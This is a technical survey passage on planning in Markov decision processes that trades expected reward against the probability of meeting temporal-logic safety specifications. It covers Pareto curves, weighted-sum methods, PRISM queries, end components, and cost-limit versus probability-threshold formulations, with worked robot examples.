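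In their smallest example, an agent chooses once among three actions, which reach the targets P₁ and P₂ with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). No single action reaches P₁ with probability at least 0.3 and P₂ with probability at least 0.6. Choosing the third action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 meets both requirements, since it reaches P₁ with probability 0.3 and P₂ with probability 0.62. If the designer raises the requirement for P₁ to 0.4, the highest achievable probability for P₂ is 0.56, so the two requirements can no longer be met together.

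Randomising over actions is enough when the only aim is to reach targets at which the run stops. General specifications may also need memory, even when the designer asks only for probabilities above zero. Etessami and colleagues show this with a process in which the agent keeps returning to a state labelled P₁ until it chooses to leave for a state labelled P₂, where it stays forever. The designer wants a positive probability of visiting P₁ infinitely often and a positive probability of visiting P₂ infinitely often. A deterministic policy achieves only one of these. A memoryless policy that leaves with a fixed positive probability on each visit eventually leaves with probability one, so its probability of visiting P₁ infinitely often is zero. To meet both requirements, the agent has to toss a coin on its first visit and remember the result, staying at P₁ forever on one outcome and leaving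 for P₂ on the other. With a fair coin, each specification holds with probability 1/2.

As with a single LTL formula, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size of the query. The automata also multiply the state space, so ten specifications with two-state automata can make the product model 1,024 times as large as the original process. Etessami and colleagues concentrate on the polynomial part of the bound because the process is far larger than the formulas in typical applications. The exponential part has little effect for one short safety rule, but the automata may become the main obstacle when a designer has a long list of conditional tasks.

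Computing the entire curve is harder than answering one question about it. Etessami and colleagues construct processes with n states and only two targets whose curves have at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n, so no algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time. They instead compute an ε-approximate Pareto curve, which is a set of achievable points such that every achievable point is, in every coordinate, at most 1 + ε times some point in the set. This takes time polynomial in the size of the process and in 1/ε.

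The approximation is relative, so when the required probability is close to one, a small ε can still allow a large relative error in the failure probability. With ε = 0.01, a point with satisfaction probability 0.981 can replace one with 0.990, which nearly doubles the failure probability. To keep the failure probability within a tenth of its true value at 0.99, ε has to be about 0.001.

### Finding the curve with weighted sums

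Etessami and colleagues note that the approximation needs only a routine for maximising weighted sums of the objectives, so faster iterative methods could replace linear programming. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) developed this idea into a practical method.

Each round fixes a weight w and uses value iteration to find a deterministic policy that maximises expected reward plus w times satisfaction probability. Value iteration computes the best score from each state by repeatedly looking one step ahead. The round also records the policy's expected reward and satisfaction probability separately, which gives a point on the curve. No policy can lie above the line of slope −w through that point. Segments between known points bound the curve from below, and the lines bound it from above. The method chooses each new weight to target a region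 where the gap between these bounds is large, and stops when the largest gap falls below a chosen tolerance.

On the delivery robot with the fast, middle and safe routes, the method needs five rounds. It first maximises reward alone and then satisfaction probability alone, which gives the (probability, reward) points (0.80, 10) and (0.99, 6). The line between them falls by 4 units of reward over 0.19 of probability, so the next weight is 4/0.19 = 21.05. At that weight the middle route scores 28.00 and the other two score 26.84, so the method finds the middle route. The last two weights are the slopes of the two new edges, and neither yields a better route.

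| Weight on satisfaction | Best route | Best score | What is then known about V(0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | fast | 10 | at most 10 |
| satisfaction only | safe | 0.99 | between 7.89 and 10 |
| 21.05 | middle | 28.00 | between 8.67 and 9.05 |
| 13.33 | fast and middle tie | 20.67 | exactly 8.67 |
| 50 | middle and safe tie | 55.50 | exactly 8.67 |

A designer who needs only a required probability of 0.90 could stop after four rounds, because the remaining round checks the edge between 0.95 and 0.99. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker give a separate algorithm for questions about a single required probability, which refines the curve only where the answer depends on it. The final policy is a mixture of the deterministic policies found along the way. Each round needs to consider only deterministic policies, because Main and Randour prove that these policies achieve every corner of the curve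 as long as every policy has finite expected payoffs.

The 2012 benchmarks compared this value-iteration method with the earlier linear-programming implementation on a 2.66 GHz computer with 8 GB of memory. On one model of a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, the running time fell from 144 seconds to 0.87. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker reported a largest speed-up of about 150 times, but only about threefold on one model of a network protocol. The largest model that value iteration solved had about 2.5 million states and took over an hour, while linear programming ran out of memory on a model with 181,129 states. These figures compare two implementations on old hardware, so they are weak evidence of how today's linear-programming solvers would perform.

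The number of rounds is probably the more lasting result. It can be exponential in the worst case, but in the benchmarks two-objective curves needed at most 11 points and three-objective curves at most 61. For one reward and one specification, the whole curve may therefore take only several times as much computation as a single point, although none of these benchmarks was designed to have many corners.

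*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) describes the method as a significant advance over linear programming and extends it with constrained convex optimisation of total rewards.

### Writing the query in PRISM

PRISM is a free model checker for systems with random behaviour, and it includes both solution methods. The manual page PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* describes three kinds of query, all written with the keyword "multi". For a robot that must deliver a parcel without entering a hazard zone, the constrained problem with a required probability of 0.90 is:

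`multi(R{"reward"}max=? [ C ], P>=0.9 [ (G !"hazard") & (F "delivered") ])`

The R term specifies the highest expected value of the reward named "reward", and C means that the reward is totalled over the run. The P term sets the required probability. With `>=8` in place of `max=?`, the query checks only whether some policy earns an expected total of at least 8 while meeting the requirement. With `Pmax=?` in place of `P>=0.9` in the original query, neither quantity has a threshold, and the query returns an approximation of the whole curve.

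On its own, `P>=0.9 [ … ]` is true only if every policy reaches a probability of at least 0.9, but inside "multi" one suitable policy is enough. A user who moves a property between the two without noticing this difference could mistake "the robot can be safe" for "the robot is always safe".

For a run of 20 steps, the designer can limit both the total and the hazard:

`multi(R{"reward"}max=? [ C<=20 ], P<=0.1 [ F<=20 "hazard" ])`

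PRISM places several restrictions on these queries:

- Rewards must belong to transitions, not states, and expected totals must satisfy the finiteness conditions of the 2012 paper.
- Linear programming handles neither step limits nor whole curves. Value iteration, the default, handles both.
- Only the "sparse" engine, which stores the model as a sparse matrix, can run the queries, and it computes values from a single initial state.
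- Fairness assumptions and interval iteration are unavailable.

The 2012 algorithms also require non-negative rewards, so a designer whose robot earns fees and pays fines can't simply enter the fines as negative rewards.

The lack of interval iteration matters most for a hard specification. On a run without a step limit, ordinary value iteration stops when its values barely change between iterations, but if convergence is slow, they can still be some way from the true answer. Interval iteration computes upper and lower bounds that converge on the answer, which limits the error. Without it, a computed satisfaction probability of 0.9001 is weak evidence that the true value is at least 0.90. A designer could require a slightly higher probability than necessary, or fix the resulting policy and check its satisfaction probability separately with a method that gives bounds.

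Other tools have similar difficulties. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) list Storm and EPMC alongside PRISM as tools for multi-objective checking. They warn that current tools give inconsistent results on models with nontrivial end components, which are groups of states where a run can circulate forever. Their method simulates randomly sampled policies instead of exploring the whole model.

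### Programs with infinitely many states

Linear programming and value iteration need a finite list of states. Even a short program can have infinitely many states, because a variable such as a counter may grow without limit. Verscht and colleagues compute trade-off curves for programs that contain coin flips and open choices, without listing the states.

The calculation works backwards from the last statement, tracking the set of achievable pairs of values. At an open choice, it combines the sets from the two branches and adds every mixture of their points. At a coin flip with probability 0.3, it adds 0.3 times a point from one branch to 0.7 times a point from the other, for every pair of points. A loop requires an invariant, which is a formula for the set that stays the same after one more pass through the loop. An unchanged set is always an upper bound on what is achievable, but proving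 that it is exact requires a further argument, such as showing that the loop always ends after a limited number of passes.

Guessing the invariant is the hard part. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 proposed one for the robot that chooses between fast and slow moves. Verscht and colleagues verified it, along with all their theorems, in the proof-checking language Lean.

Another of their programs describes a gambler. In each round the player either cashes out or gambles. A gamble adds 1 to the winnings with probability 2/3; otherwise the player loses everything and the game ends. The two objectives are the expected number of rounds and the expected winnings. A player who gambles at most three times expects 2.41 rounds and winnings of 0.89. Allowing a fourth gamble changes these to 2.60 and 0.79. Each further gamble allowed adds another corner to the curve, and the corners approach 3 rounds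 and no winnings, the result of never cashing out. Because there are infinitely many corners, weighted sums can approximate the curve but cannot produce a complete list of them.

The gambler can reach the limit of that curve by gambling forever. In other infinite models, no policy reaches the limit, and Verscht and colleagues call such points "almost achievable". Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for setting off with a parcel and can first run any number of checks, where n checks leave a failure probability of 1/2ⁿ. Ten checks are enough for a required probability of 0.999, and V(p) = 1 for every p below one. But no policy delivers the parcel with probability one, because any finite number of checks leaves some risk and a robot that checks forever never sets off. The calculus includes limit points, so its curve for this robot would contain the point with reward 1 and satisfaction probability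 1, even though no policy achieves it.

In finite models with objectives of the kind Verscht and colleagues consider, each point on the curve can be achieved exactly by some policy. Their procedure for building a policy needs an optimal policy for each weighted sum it uses, and in infinite models one may not exist. For the robot with unlimited checks, no policy maximises the satisfaction probability, even if reward is ignored.

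## How the trade-off changes when runs never end

A patrol robot or a process controller may run without end. For endless runs, planners use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. For some formulas, such as F G parked ("from some point on, stay parked"), the automaton also has optional jumps, and the policy chooses when to take one.

### End components

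In a finite product model, an endless run must eventually settle somewhere. The places where it can settle are called end components. An end component consists of a set of states and a set of allowed actions for each of them, such that:

- no allowed action can take the run out of the set
- the allowed actions can take the run from any state in the set to any other.

The results in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) rely on the lemma that, under any policy, the states a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one.

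An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. An agent that enters one and keeps choosing at random among its allowed actions visits every state in it infinitely often with probability one, so the run satisfies the specification. A run that eventually stays among non-accepting states violates it. The highest satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which a linear programme for reaching target states can compute.

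Suppose a robot must recharge infinitely often, and one action on the warehouse floor has a 1% chance of dropping it into a basement without a charger. Without that action, the floor is an accepting end component. The basement is a non-accepting end component, and a robot that kept using the action would end up there with probability one.

How often a run visits an accepting state doesn't affect whether it satisfies the specification, as long as the visits never stop. Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* that an accepting transition every ten steps is as good as one at every step.

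### Recurrence can cost almost nothing

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each working step and 0 for each recharging step, with the specification G F charging. If it recharges every n steps, its long-run average reward is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for n = 10 and 0.999 for n = 1,000. Every choice of n satisfies the specification with probability one. Because the average approaches 1 as n grows, the curve is flat, with V(p) = 1 for every required probability p, including one, although no fixed n earns an average of 1.

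A policy with unlimited memory can reach the maximum average reward while still recharging infinitely often. The robot works for one step and recharges, works for two steps and recharges, then three, and so on. After 100 recharges it has worked for 5,050 of 5,150 steps, or 98%, and this share tends to 100%. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use a similar example to show why finite memory falls short. A finite-memory policy that visits the required state infinitely often with probability one must spend some positive fraction f of its time there, so its average reward is at most 1 − f. In their example, the trip to the required state and back takes two unrewarded steps, so a policy that collects k rewards between trips averages k/(k + 2). With k = 198, a finite-memory policy comes within 0.01 of the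 maximum.

Chatterjee and Doyen prove that in any accepting end component, some policy satisfies the specification with probability one and also achieves the best long-run average reward that the component allows. This policy combines one that maximises the average with one that takes the shortest expected route to the accepting state. Achieving the best average exactly requires infinite memory in general, but finite memory is enough for any lower average.

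This small shortfall can matter a lot if the specification includes a minimum average reward. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues distinguish the expected average from the probability that a single run reaches a given average in *Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2011). If a file server gives 20% of users 2,000 kB per second and the rest 20, the expected speed is 416, which no user gets. An example in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) has two states, each giving its own kind of reward while the agent stays there. Moving between them gives no reward. If a run must average at least 0.5 of each reward, a policy that alternates between the states for longer and longer stays succeeds with probability one, while every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability zero.

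No real battery lasts through ever longer working periods, so G F charging is probably the wrong formula for this robot. "Recharge at least once in every 100 steps" is a safety formula, and it lowers the highest average reward to 0.99. Velasquez and colleagues let the designer set bounds on the long-run share of time in chosen states, for example by requiring the robot to spend at least 5% of its steps charging. Their integer programme finds the deterministic policy with the highest expected reward that meets both the formula and these bounds. Chatterjee and Doyen also study the condition that stored energy never falls below zero. Finite memory is enough to meet this condition, even when a recurrence formula is added.

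Requiring recurrence reduces reward little because the robot can keep doing its highest-reward work between visits to the charger. The formula F G parked prevents this because its accepting end component contains only parked states, where the robot earns no reward, so V(p) = 1 − p. No finite part of a run can violate either formula. Kazemi and colleagues call both "absolute liveness" specifications, meaning that adding any finite beginning to a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. They show that if the agent can get from every state to every other, the highest satisfaction probability of such a specification is either zero or one, but this does not determine how much reward the agent must give up.

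What remains of the trade-off is where a run settles. Let y_C be the probability that it settles in the maximal end component C, one that no larger end component contains, and let g_C be the best long-run average there. Then:

V(p) = sup Σ y_C g_C, subject to Σ y_C ≥ p over the accepting components C.

The supremum is over the values of y_C that some policy can produce. Brázdil and colleagues use a similar separation in their linear programme for several expected averages. One group of variables describes how the run reaches a component, and another describes how often the agent takes each action after settling. For every component, the total action frequency must equal the probability of settling there. Their policies need only two memory states, one for before settling and one for after. If the objectives are all expected averages, with no recurrence formula, every point on the curve has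 a policy that achieves it.

### A little randomness in place of endless memory

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) minimises cost only among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability. The cost has two parts, the total before the run settles and the long-run average afterwards, with a weight on the average that the designer chooses.

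The method first finds the accepting end components, leaving out any action that might lead to a rejecting component. Within each accepting component, it finds a low-cost policy that keeps visiting an accepting state. It then finds the lowest-cost policy that reaches these components with the highest possible probability, and joins the policies.

In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, the lowest-cost behaviour within a component fails to satisfy the specification. An agent can go back and forth between two states at a cost of 4 per step, never visiting the accepting state, or take a three-step loop through that state at a cost of 7 + 7 + 4, or 6 per step. Choosing between the two loops with equal probability satisfies the specification. Voloshin and colleagues give the cost of doing so as 5, the simple average of the two loops' costs per step. Allowing for the loops' different lengths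 gives an average cost of 13 over an average of 2.5 steps, or 5.2 per step.

They recommend a policy that nearly always goes back and forth and only occasionally takes the longer loop. If it does so with probability η each time, its cost per step is

(8 + 10η)/(2 + η),

or about 4.03 for η = 0.01. Any positive η satisfies the specification with probability one, but at η = 0 the satisfaction probability drops to zero. There is again no best choice, and the algorithm aims for a cost within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. The random policy needs no counter, which makes it simpler than a fixed schedule, but the time between visits has no upper limit. With η = 0.01, the agent has a 0.7% chance of completing 500 short loops in a row. For a battery, the fixed schedule is the better choice.

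Kazemi and colleagues design a reward for reinforcement learning that encourages occasional accepting transitions. With a small probability at each step, their agent enters a mode in which it is penalized until it makes an accepting transition. A smaller probability brings the average reward closer to the optimum, and gradually reducing the probability to zero gives an optimal policy with infinite memory. On their two-state example, the learned policy satisfied the recurrence formula with probability one and earned an average reward of 0.999 out of a possible 1.

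### Postponement under discounting

With discounted reward, even a task that the agent has to do only once can have no best solution. Suppose a robot earns 1 per working step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the specification is F inspected. The inspection takes one step and earns nothing. A robot that never inspects earns 100 in total. Inspecting at step t reduces this by 0.99ᵗ:

| Step of the inspection | Total discounted reward |
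|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 100 | 99.63 |
| 500 | 99.99 |
| never | 100, but the specification fails |

The robot always earns slightly more by waiting one more step, but if it always waits, it never inspects. V(p) is therefore 100 for every p, but no policy earns 100 with a positive satisfaction probability. The earlier robot with unlimited checks could not reach its limit because its model had infinitely many states. This model has only a few, and discounting alone causes the problem. Under a long-run average, a single inspection does not lower the reward no matter when it happens, so the robot has no reason to delay or hurry.

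A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot must inspect within its first 50 steps, it earns the most by inspecting at the last permitted step. Another option is to discount within the logic, so that satisfying the formula sooner gives a higher score. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that with a single discount factor, the memory an optimal policy needs can grow as the factor rises, and that with several factors, the policy may need infinite memory. The score is also no longer a satisfaction probability, so a designer who requires a particular probability would have to check it separately.

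*Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) keeps ordinary LTL, requires the formula to hold with probability one, and considers only deterministic stationary policies in the product model. A finite model has finitely many such policies, so if any of them satisfies the formula with probability one, a best one exists. Under such a policy, the inspection robot can't wait 500 steps before inspecting, because it has to make the same choice to work or inspect every time. It must inspect at once and earns 99. A stationary policy that inspects with probability 0.001 at each step would also satisfy the formula with probability one and would earn about 99.91, so allowing only deterministic policies lowers the reward by almost one unit here.

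The method for endless runs needs two occupancy measures, while the programme for finite runs needs only one. The measure for reward, y(x, a), is again an expected number of visits, but a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. The specification does not discount later steps, so these discounted numbers are unsuitable for it.

For the specification, the method adds a goal state and changes each accepting transition so that it leads there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1. If ζ = 0.9, a run has a 99.5% chance of reaching the goal within 50 accepting transitions. A run that would otherwise make infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability one. A stationary policy reaches the goal with probability one if and only if it satisfies the formula with probability one. The second measure, x(x, a), is the undiscounted expected number of times the agent takes a in x before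 reaching the goal. A linear constraint sets the total flow into the goal to one.

Without a further condition, the two measures could come from different policies, one that earns reward and another that satisfies the formula. Requiring equal action probabilities would mean equating ratios of unknowns, which is not linear. Kalagarla and colleagues instead introduce a binary variable Δ(x, a) for each state and action, with these conditions:

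- Σₐ Δ(x, a) ≤ 1 in every state x
- if Δ(x, a) = 0, then both x(x, a) = 0 and y(x, a) = 0.

Each state then has at most one permitted action, and both measures must use it. Solvers can handle the resulting mixed-integer linear programme, but it can take much longer to solve than an ordinary linear programme.

In their first case study, a robot on a grid must reach one of two kinds of safe cell and stay in cells of that kind forever, without entering an unsafe cell. To satisfy the formula, the robot must make one of three first moves and then rest, and the programme picks the move with the highest discounted reward. The computation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 product states.

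In the second, harder case study, a robot in a nursery must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger, always avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if it disturbs the baby by staying too long. Each move sends the robot sideways with probability 0.2. The automaton has 57 states, so the product model for a grid of 20 cells has 1,140. Solving the programme took less than ten minutes. Lowering the reward for upward moves from 2 to 1 produced a policy that moved up less often while still satisfying the formula.

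Running times varied unpredictably. On a grid of 100 cells, the programme took 46 seconds with a reward of 10 at the baby's location and 5,092 seconds with a reward of 50, although the number of variables and constraints was the same. The method also computes only the p = 1 end of the curve, and only for deterministic stationary policies. Kalagarla and colleagues leave lower satisfaction probabilities to future work.

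### Safety and the reward after a violation

A safety formula has a different effect on the long-run average. Suppose that at each step a robot chooses between a risky action that pays 1 and has a 0.01 chance of causing a crash, and a safe action that pays 0.8. The specification is G ¬crash. A robot that takes infinitely many risky steps crashes with probability one, so a run without a crash almost surely contains only finitely many of them, and its long-run average is 0.8.

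A required probability of 0.90 allows ten risky steps, since 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 and an eleventh would lower it to 0.895. Those ten steps yield 2 more units of reward in total than ten safe steps, but this gain does not change the average reward over an endless run.

Whether there is still a trade-off depends on what the robot earns after a crash. If it can continue to work, it has nothing left to protect and can take risky steps forever, for an average of 1. The product model then has two end components: safe steps before any crash, with a best average of 0.8, and everything after a crash, with a best average of 1. The formula for V gives

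V(p) = 0.8p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.2p.

The robot reaches this value by randomly picking an always-safe policy with probability p and an always-risky one otherwise. If reward stops at the crash, a crashed run's average reward is zero, so the best policy is always to take safe steps, and V is constant at 0.8.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Average if reward continues | Average if reward stops | Average over runs without a crash |
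|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ten risky steps, then safe unless it has crashed | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.724 | 0.80 |
| Always safe with probability 0.90, otherwise always risky | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Always risky | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | undefined |

On the first curve, average reward falls by 0.002 for each percentage point of safety, but this is a real loss only if the reward earned by crashed robots has real value. The specification does not cover this, so the designer has to define the reward after a violation as part of the problem. If a crash destroys the robot, the reward should stop. If the violation is a delivery van breaking a speed limit, the later deliveries do have value, but the designer may not want the van to speed for the rest of its life. The formula would then have to limit later breaches as well. Quatmann and Katoen (2021), in *Multi-objective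 Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, mention earlier work that maximises the long-run reward while a system is operational, subject to constraints on its repair.

The last column of the table leaves out violating runs, as Voloshin and colleagues do when they calculate cost. This works well in their method because they use cost only to compare policies that already have the highest satisfaction probability. With a lower required probability, leaving out violating runs could reward deliberate failure. Suppose a robot's successful deliveries earn 8 on nine days in ten and 3 on the other, for an average of 7.5. If the required probability is 0.90, the robot could fail on every low-earning day and raise its average over successful runs to 8.

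Costs attached only to final outcomes can also favour the wrong policy. In another example from Voloshin and colleagues, one route always exposes a data packet to a hacker, who reads it and passes it on. On the other route, a hacker steals the packet with probability q, and otherwise it arrives safely. Let R be the recurring cost after the packet arrives and S the recurring cost after a theft. The average cost is R for the first route and qS + (1 − q)R for the second, so the second has the lower average cost only if S is less than R. Only the second route can satisfy "always be safe", but to favour it the designer would have to assign a lower cost to theft than to delivery.

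With discounting, early risks have more effect on the total reward. If reward stops at a crash and the discount factor is 0.9, the always-safe robot earns 8 in total and the always-risky one earns 9.17. Ten risky steps followed by safe ones earn 8.80, so a required probability of 0.90 now allows a real gain over complete safety. A designer who cares about both early gains and the long run can also treat them as separate objectives. Quatmann and Katoen extend the weighted-sum method of Forejt and colleagues to combinations of total and long-run average reward. In their worked example, one policy has a long-run average of 4 but an expected loss of 2 along the way, while another averages 3 and loses nothing. A designer who considered only the long-run average would always choose the first.

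## Probability thresholds compared with cost limits, certainty and strict priority

A required probability limits the share of runs that violate the specification. Designers often state safety requirements in other forms, which can lead to very different policies for the same decision process.

### Limits on expected cost

Much work on safe reinforcement learning attaches a cost to each unsafe step and limits the expected total cost of a run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint and describe this one as among the most popular. If every violation costs 1, the limit applies to the average number of violations per run. Here are three policies, tested against a required probability of 0.95 and a cost limit of 0.1:

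| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Average violations | Meets 0.95? | Within cost limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in 10% of runs | 0.90 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| Ten violations in 1% of runs | 0.99 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Ten violations in 5% of runs | 0.95 | 0.5 | yes | no |

The cost limit cannot separate the policies with satisfaction probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, although one fails ten times as often as the other.

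A cost limit does still guarantee something about the satisfaction probability. Let N be the number of violations in a run. Because N is never negative, Markov's inequality gives Pr(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k for every k above zero. Setting k = 1 gives

Pr(φ) = 1 − Pr(N ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − E[N].

A cost limit of 0.1 therefore guarantees a satisfaction probability of at least 0.90. To guarantee 0.95, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.05, which rules out all three policies in the table, even the one that succeeds 99% of the time. A limit of 1 or more gives no guarantee, because the agent could violate the specification once in every run.

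Cost limits have the advantage of restricting how often a run can contain many violations. If the expected number of violations is limited to 0.1, at most 1% of runs can contain ten or more. A required probability does not limit the number of violations in a failed run. A designer who cares how long a robot stays in the hazard zone may want both kinds of limit.

Wachi and colleagues call the cost-limited problem a conservative approximation because every policy that keeps the expected number of violations within δ also meets a required probability of 1 − δ, but some policies that meet that probability exceed the cost limit. Using the cost limit can therefore reduce reward. Suppose a fast route earns 10 and leads into the hazard zone in 5% of runs, for four steps each time, while a safe route earns 6 and never does. The fast route meets a required probability of 0.90, but it averages 0.2 unsafe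 steps, so under a cost limit of 0.1 the robot can take it only half the time. The robot then earns 8 on average and has a satisfaction probability of 0.975, well above the required 0.90. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds that also support constraining the probability directly.

The difference disappears if each run incurs a cost at most once. In the product model, the designer can assign a cost of 1 when the automaton moves from "clear" to "violated" and no cost afterwards. N is then 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of a violation, and a cost limit of δ is the same as a required probability of 1 − δ.

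Discounting breaks this equivalence. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the expected cost of entering a failure state as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives the exact relation, in which the discounted cost is the probability of a violation by a random time that equals h with probability (1 − γ)γʰ. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always violates the specification at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.0066, so it meets a cost limit of 0.1 even though its probability of satisfying the specification is zero.

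For runs of fixed length, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens the guarantee. They set a cost limit that, without discounting, would keep the failure probability within δ. With discounting, the bound on the failure probability rises to κδ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps of the run. For δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, κ is about 1.7, so the guaranteed satisfaction probability falls from 0.95 to 0.91. For 500 steps, the length of a ten-second episode for their humanoid robot, κ is about 30, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 1.

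Their robots were safer than these bounds suggest. Mestres and colleagues also had a practical reason for using a cost at each step, since a single pass-or-fail signal per run tended to stall learning.

A limit on each step can also leave a high probability of violation over a whole run. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes a constraint on the expected cost at each step. If each violation costs 1 and violations at different steps are independent, an agent exactly at a limit of 0.01 has only a 0.37 probability of completing 100 steps without a violation. Another constraint in the survey keeps the total cost of a run within a limit with probability one. If that limit is three violations, the agent may commit three in every run.

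### Almost-sure and sure satisfaction

A required probability of 0.999 is much weaker than certainty when a system runs many times. A robot that meets it exactly has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a violation. A required probability of one, called almost-sure satisfaction, raises that chance to 100%.

Sure satisfaction is stricter still, because it requires every run the policy can produce to satisfy the specification, including runs with probability zero. Suppose a robot keeps trying a door that opens with probability 1/2 on each attempt. It gets through almost surely but not surely, because it could keep failing forever.

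For safety formulas in finite models, the distinction between sure and almost-sure satisfaction makes no difference to what the agent can achieve. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that some policy avoids a set of bad states with probability one exactly when some policy surely avoids them. This is because reaching a bad state takes finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a positive probability. The same reasoning covers every specification on runs with a fixed number of steps, so the distinction matters mainly for tasks without a deadline and for recurrence.

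Sure satisfaction depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in their estimated probabilities do not affect it. But a fault with a probability of one in a trillion can make sure satisfaction impossible, while hardly affecting whether a required probability of 0.999999 can be met.

A designer can combine certainty with a probability threshold, for example by requiring that every run avoid the hazard zone and that the robot deliver its parcel with probability at least 0.95. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) studies this combination for parity conditions, which give each state a number and require the highest number that occurs infinitely often in a run to be even. Any LTL formula can be written as a parity condition on a suitable product model.

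Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is in NP ∩ coNP, which means that a computer can efficiently check a proof of either a "yes" or a "no" answer. The same is true with the sure condition alone. But carrying out the policy may be harder. A comparison in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) lists policies as needing infinite memory when a sure parity condition is combined with a parity threshold, but finite memory when the threshold is on reaching a target.

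*Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (Sproston, 2026) extends these combinations to systems with real-valued clocks. In one example, an agent has one unit of time to leave its starting location. After any positive delay, it can make an attempt that reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns it to the start. It can also leave for a different location. The agent can fit infinitely many attempts into the one unit by waiting half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and so reach the target with probability one.

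However, if every attempt fails, the run takes infinitely many steps within a single unit of time, which is physically unrealistic. If time must surely continue without limit, that run is ruled out, so the agent has to give up after some number n of attempts and reaches the target with probability at most 1 − 1/2ⁿ. It can therefore meet any required probability below one, but not one itself.

Sproston solves such problems by converting the timed system into an ordinary finite decision process, which may be exponentially larger. These results on combined requirements show whether a suitable policy exists, but finding the one with the highest reward is a further problem.

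### Strict priority for the specification

A designer can maximise the satisfaction probability and use reward only to break ties, instead of choosing a required probability. This approach, called lexicographic optimisation, selects the right-hand end of the reward–probability curve. For the delivery robot with three routes, it selects the safe route, which has a satisfaction probability of 0.99 and a reward of 6.

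Now add a route with a satisfaction probability of 0.991 and a reward of 1. Strict priority switches to it, giving up 5 units of reward to raise the satisfaction probability by a tenth of a percentage point. With a required probability of 0.99, the robot would stay on the safe route. Strict priority can also hide a serious problem, because it returns a policy even if none succeeds more than 60% of the time. A required probability of 0.95 would then have no solution, and the designer would know that something has to change.

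Busatto-Gaston and colleagues apply strict priority to staying safe and then to the long-run average reward over runs that stay safe. Write v(s) for the highest possible probability of staying safe from state s. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Keep action a in state s only if v(s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′), so that taking it does not lower the best possible probability.
2. Remove states where v(s) = 0 and replace each remaining transition probability with P(s, a, s′) v(s′)/v(s).
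3. Find the policy with the highest long-run average reward in the resulting model.

The new probabilities are the original ones conditional on the run staying safe. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to A, where the robot can stay safe for certain, or to B, where its best chance of staying safe is 0.8. Before the action, v is 0.9, so the new probabilities are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for B. If the robot then averages 2 per step from A and 5 from B, its average over safe runs is 3.33.

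The algorithm takes polynomial time. It works because the policies that use only the remaining actions are exactly those with the highest probability of staying safe. This is not true for reaching a target, because waiting in place may leave the best possible probability unchanged, even though a robot that always waits never arrives. In that case, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues minimise the expected number of steps in the reduced model, which rules out waiting forever.

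Their experiments show how much the second objective can matter. A robot on a slippery frozen lake has to reach a target without falling into a hole. When the model checker Storm maximised only the probability of arriving, it returned a policy that took 345 steps on average in successful runs. Another policy with the same probability of success took 34. On 100 random layouts, Storm's policies took at least ten times as many steps as necessary in 69% of cases.

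### Reward from satisfying runs only

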